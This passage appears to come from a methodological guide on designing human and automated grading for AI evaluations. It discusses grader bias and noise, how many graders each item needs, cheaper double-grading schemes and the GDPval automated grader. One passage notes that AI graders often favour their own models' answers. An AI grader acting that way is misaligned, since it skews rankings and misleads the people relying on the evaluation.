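Extra graders also help when each output needs its own verdict, as in an answer key. Using three graders instead of one cuts the noise variance in an output's grade from 2 to 0.67, while grading more outputs doesn't make that grade any more accurate. Grant applications also need individual verdicts. Guthrie and colleagues describe two studies, on different funding schemes, that weighed more reproducible decisions against the burden on reviewers. One found that five reviewers per application were best, and the other found that eleven were.

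The formula also omits grader bias, which can be much larger than the other terms when only a few people grade. If *G* people share the work equally, grader bias adds V(grader)/*G* to the variance. With V(grader) = 0.25, as in the earlier five-point example, one person grading 600 outputs gives a total variance of 0.255. Three people who all grade the same 200 outputs reduce it to 0.092, and three people who each grade a different 200 reduce it to 0.088. The improvement therefore comes from having more people, not from having more grades per output.

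An organiser who wants to rank AI models can remove much of this error at no extra cost by having the same person grade every model's output on a task, so that the grader's strictness cancels out in the comparison.

### Two apparently conflicting findings

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested these choices on real grades. Professional translators had marked the errors in mostly AI-generated translations of 181 documents into German and Chinese. Because three translators had graded every translation, the researchers could simulate smaller studies by drawing subsets of the grades. They called a ranking stable if every statistically significant difference between systems in one simulated study pointed the same way in another.

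Rankings were consistently more stable when one translator rated each document than when two translators rated each of half as many documents. They were also much more stable when the same translator rated all the systems' versions of a document. For German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations without restriction. Rescaling each translator's scores to the same average and spread usually helped a little, most of all when translations were poorly assigned. The study covered only expert raters and rankings.

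Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that adding graders per item is often better than adding items. In their work, however, people label items such as social media comments rather than grade AI outputs, and each AI model's score depends on how well its labels match theirs. The researchers simulated one model that answers as people do and another with added noise, then looked for the smallest number of human labels that could show a significant difference between the two models.

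| Labelled material | To compare majority labels | To compare the full split of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| Offensive texts from several cultures | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |

For majority labels, these results agree with Riley and colleagues' advice. They conflict with it only when the aim is to measure the split of opinion, which one label per comment can't measure. Suppose 60% of people find a comment offensive. One model correctly predicts a 60-40 split, while another predicts 100-0. With one grader per comment, the observed split is always 100-0 or 0-100. If the error is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and observed shares, the correct model's error averages 0.96 and the other's 0.80,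 so the wrong model scores better. Adding more such comments would only make that result look more certain. With 100 graders per comment, the errors are about 0.08 and 0.80.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found a similar contrast for numerical ratings. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to people's average rating, adding items helped most. A small change in one rating often leaves the winner of an item unchanged. When they instead measured how far each model was from that average, every such change affected the result, and adding graders per item helped most. With 1,000 items, detecting a significant difference on that measure took at least 25 graders per item.

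*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) says that the usual three to five graders per item are often too few. This is true for measuring a range of opinion, but too broad as general advice. In simulations by Korn and Welty's team, majority labels mostly did best with one or a few graders. One exception was a set of tweets with twelve possible labels, which needed about 100 graders per item, presumably because the votes were split so many ways.

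The small budgets in the right-hand column also call for some caution, because a thousand labels at 140 per item cover only about seven items. That was enough in the simulation because it added noise to the worse model on every item. A real model might do badly on only one subject, and seven items could easily miss it. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other kinds of noise or check their results with newly collected labels.

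Those simulations also treated the labels on different items as independent, although the same person usually labels many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real labels in ways that preserved each person's habits. On the toxic comments, where the same people had labelled batches of 20, the number of labels needed to compare majority labels rose from 500 to 2,500. An evaluation can therefore be several times too small if its power calculation doesn't account for who gave each grade.

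### Cheaper designs

Using a third grader only for large disagreements saves nearly a third of the grading needed when three people grade everything. In the English-Polish study of medical diagnoses, two physicians graded all 360 answers and a third graded only 18, for a total of 738 grades instead of 1,080. This approach suits verdicts on individual outputs. For comparing averages, even the second physician's time might have been better spent on more cases.

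Another option is to have one person grade everything and a second grade a random sample. Ben Shitrit and colleagues did this when they checked whether citations were relevant. Two researchers independently judged a random tenth of the citations, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.91. For 600 outputs, double-grading 60 adds 10% to the grading cost. Half the average squared difference between the two grades estimates the combined variance of grader bias and noise. If the true value is 2, an estimate from 60 pairs will usually fall between about 1.35 and 2.8, which is precise enough for planning the next round. But double-grading a sample mainly measures the error rather than reducing it, because the other 540 grades are as noisy as before.

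Organisers can also simplify the grading. Guthrie and colleagues describe a trial in which shorter grant applications and smaller panels cut review costs by an estimated 33% to 78%. The simplified and existing processes led to the same funding decision about 75% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how often two ordinary panels would have agreed.

An automated grader can mark errors first for a person to edit. In their later study of second passes over AI translations, Riley and colleagues compared this with having people mark errors from scratch. Editing took 12% less time for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German, and the edited marks generally agreed better with marks that other translators had checked twice. However, a few translators accepted far too many of the false marks planted in a related test.

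Replacing people with an automated grader saves much more but is harder to justify. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This small gap can understate the difference, because averaging experts' grades partly cancels their errors, while an automated grader can repeat the same bias on every output. Patwardhan and colleagues built theirs on GPT-5, and it agreed less well with people about the work of capable OpenAI models. They link this to evidence that AI models often favour their own answers, and do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

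A mixed design uses the automated grader on everything and people on a random sample. The automated grades can then make the human average more precise. If automated grades are plentiful and their correlation with human grades is ρ, each human grade is worth up to 1 / (1 − ρ²) human grades alone. For yes-or-no verdicts that split evenly, 66% agreement means a correlation of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32, so 200 human grades would be worth about 223. With 90% agreement, they would be worth about 556.

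The figure of 223 is only a rough guide, because GDPval's agreement measure gives half credit for some ties. It still suggests that an automated grader of this quality saves few human grades, partly because human grades contain noise that no automated grader can predict. The organiser should check a sample of each new model's outputs, because a grader that is fair to one model may favour another.

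The best design depends mainly on what the grades are for:

| Purpose | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rank several AI models | Many tasks, one grader per task for all the models' outputs, and a second grader on a random tenth | Single verdicts are unreliable |
| Compare a model's average with a fixed standard | Many outputs, one grader each, with the work spread evenly over many people | A bias shared by the whole pool remains |
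| Reach a verdict on each output | Two graders, a third where they disagree, and a check on some outputs where they agree | Costs at least twice as much per output |
| Evaluate a small, fixed set of outputs | Three or more graders on every output | The outputs may not be typical |
| Measure the range of opinion | Dozens of graders per output, and as many outputs as the budget allows | May miss problems confined to a few subjects |
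| Compare versions quickly during development | An automated grader, with people grading a random sample from each version | The automated grader may favour some models |
| Compare AI work with human work | Any of the above designs with people as graders, plus source blinding | Heavy editing can remove features that users value |
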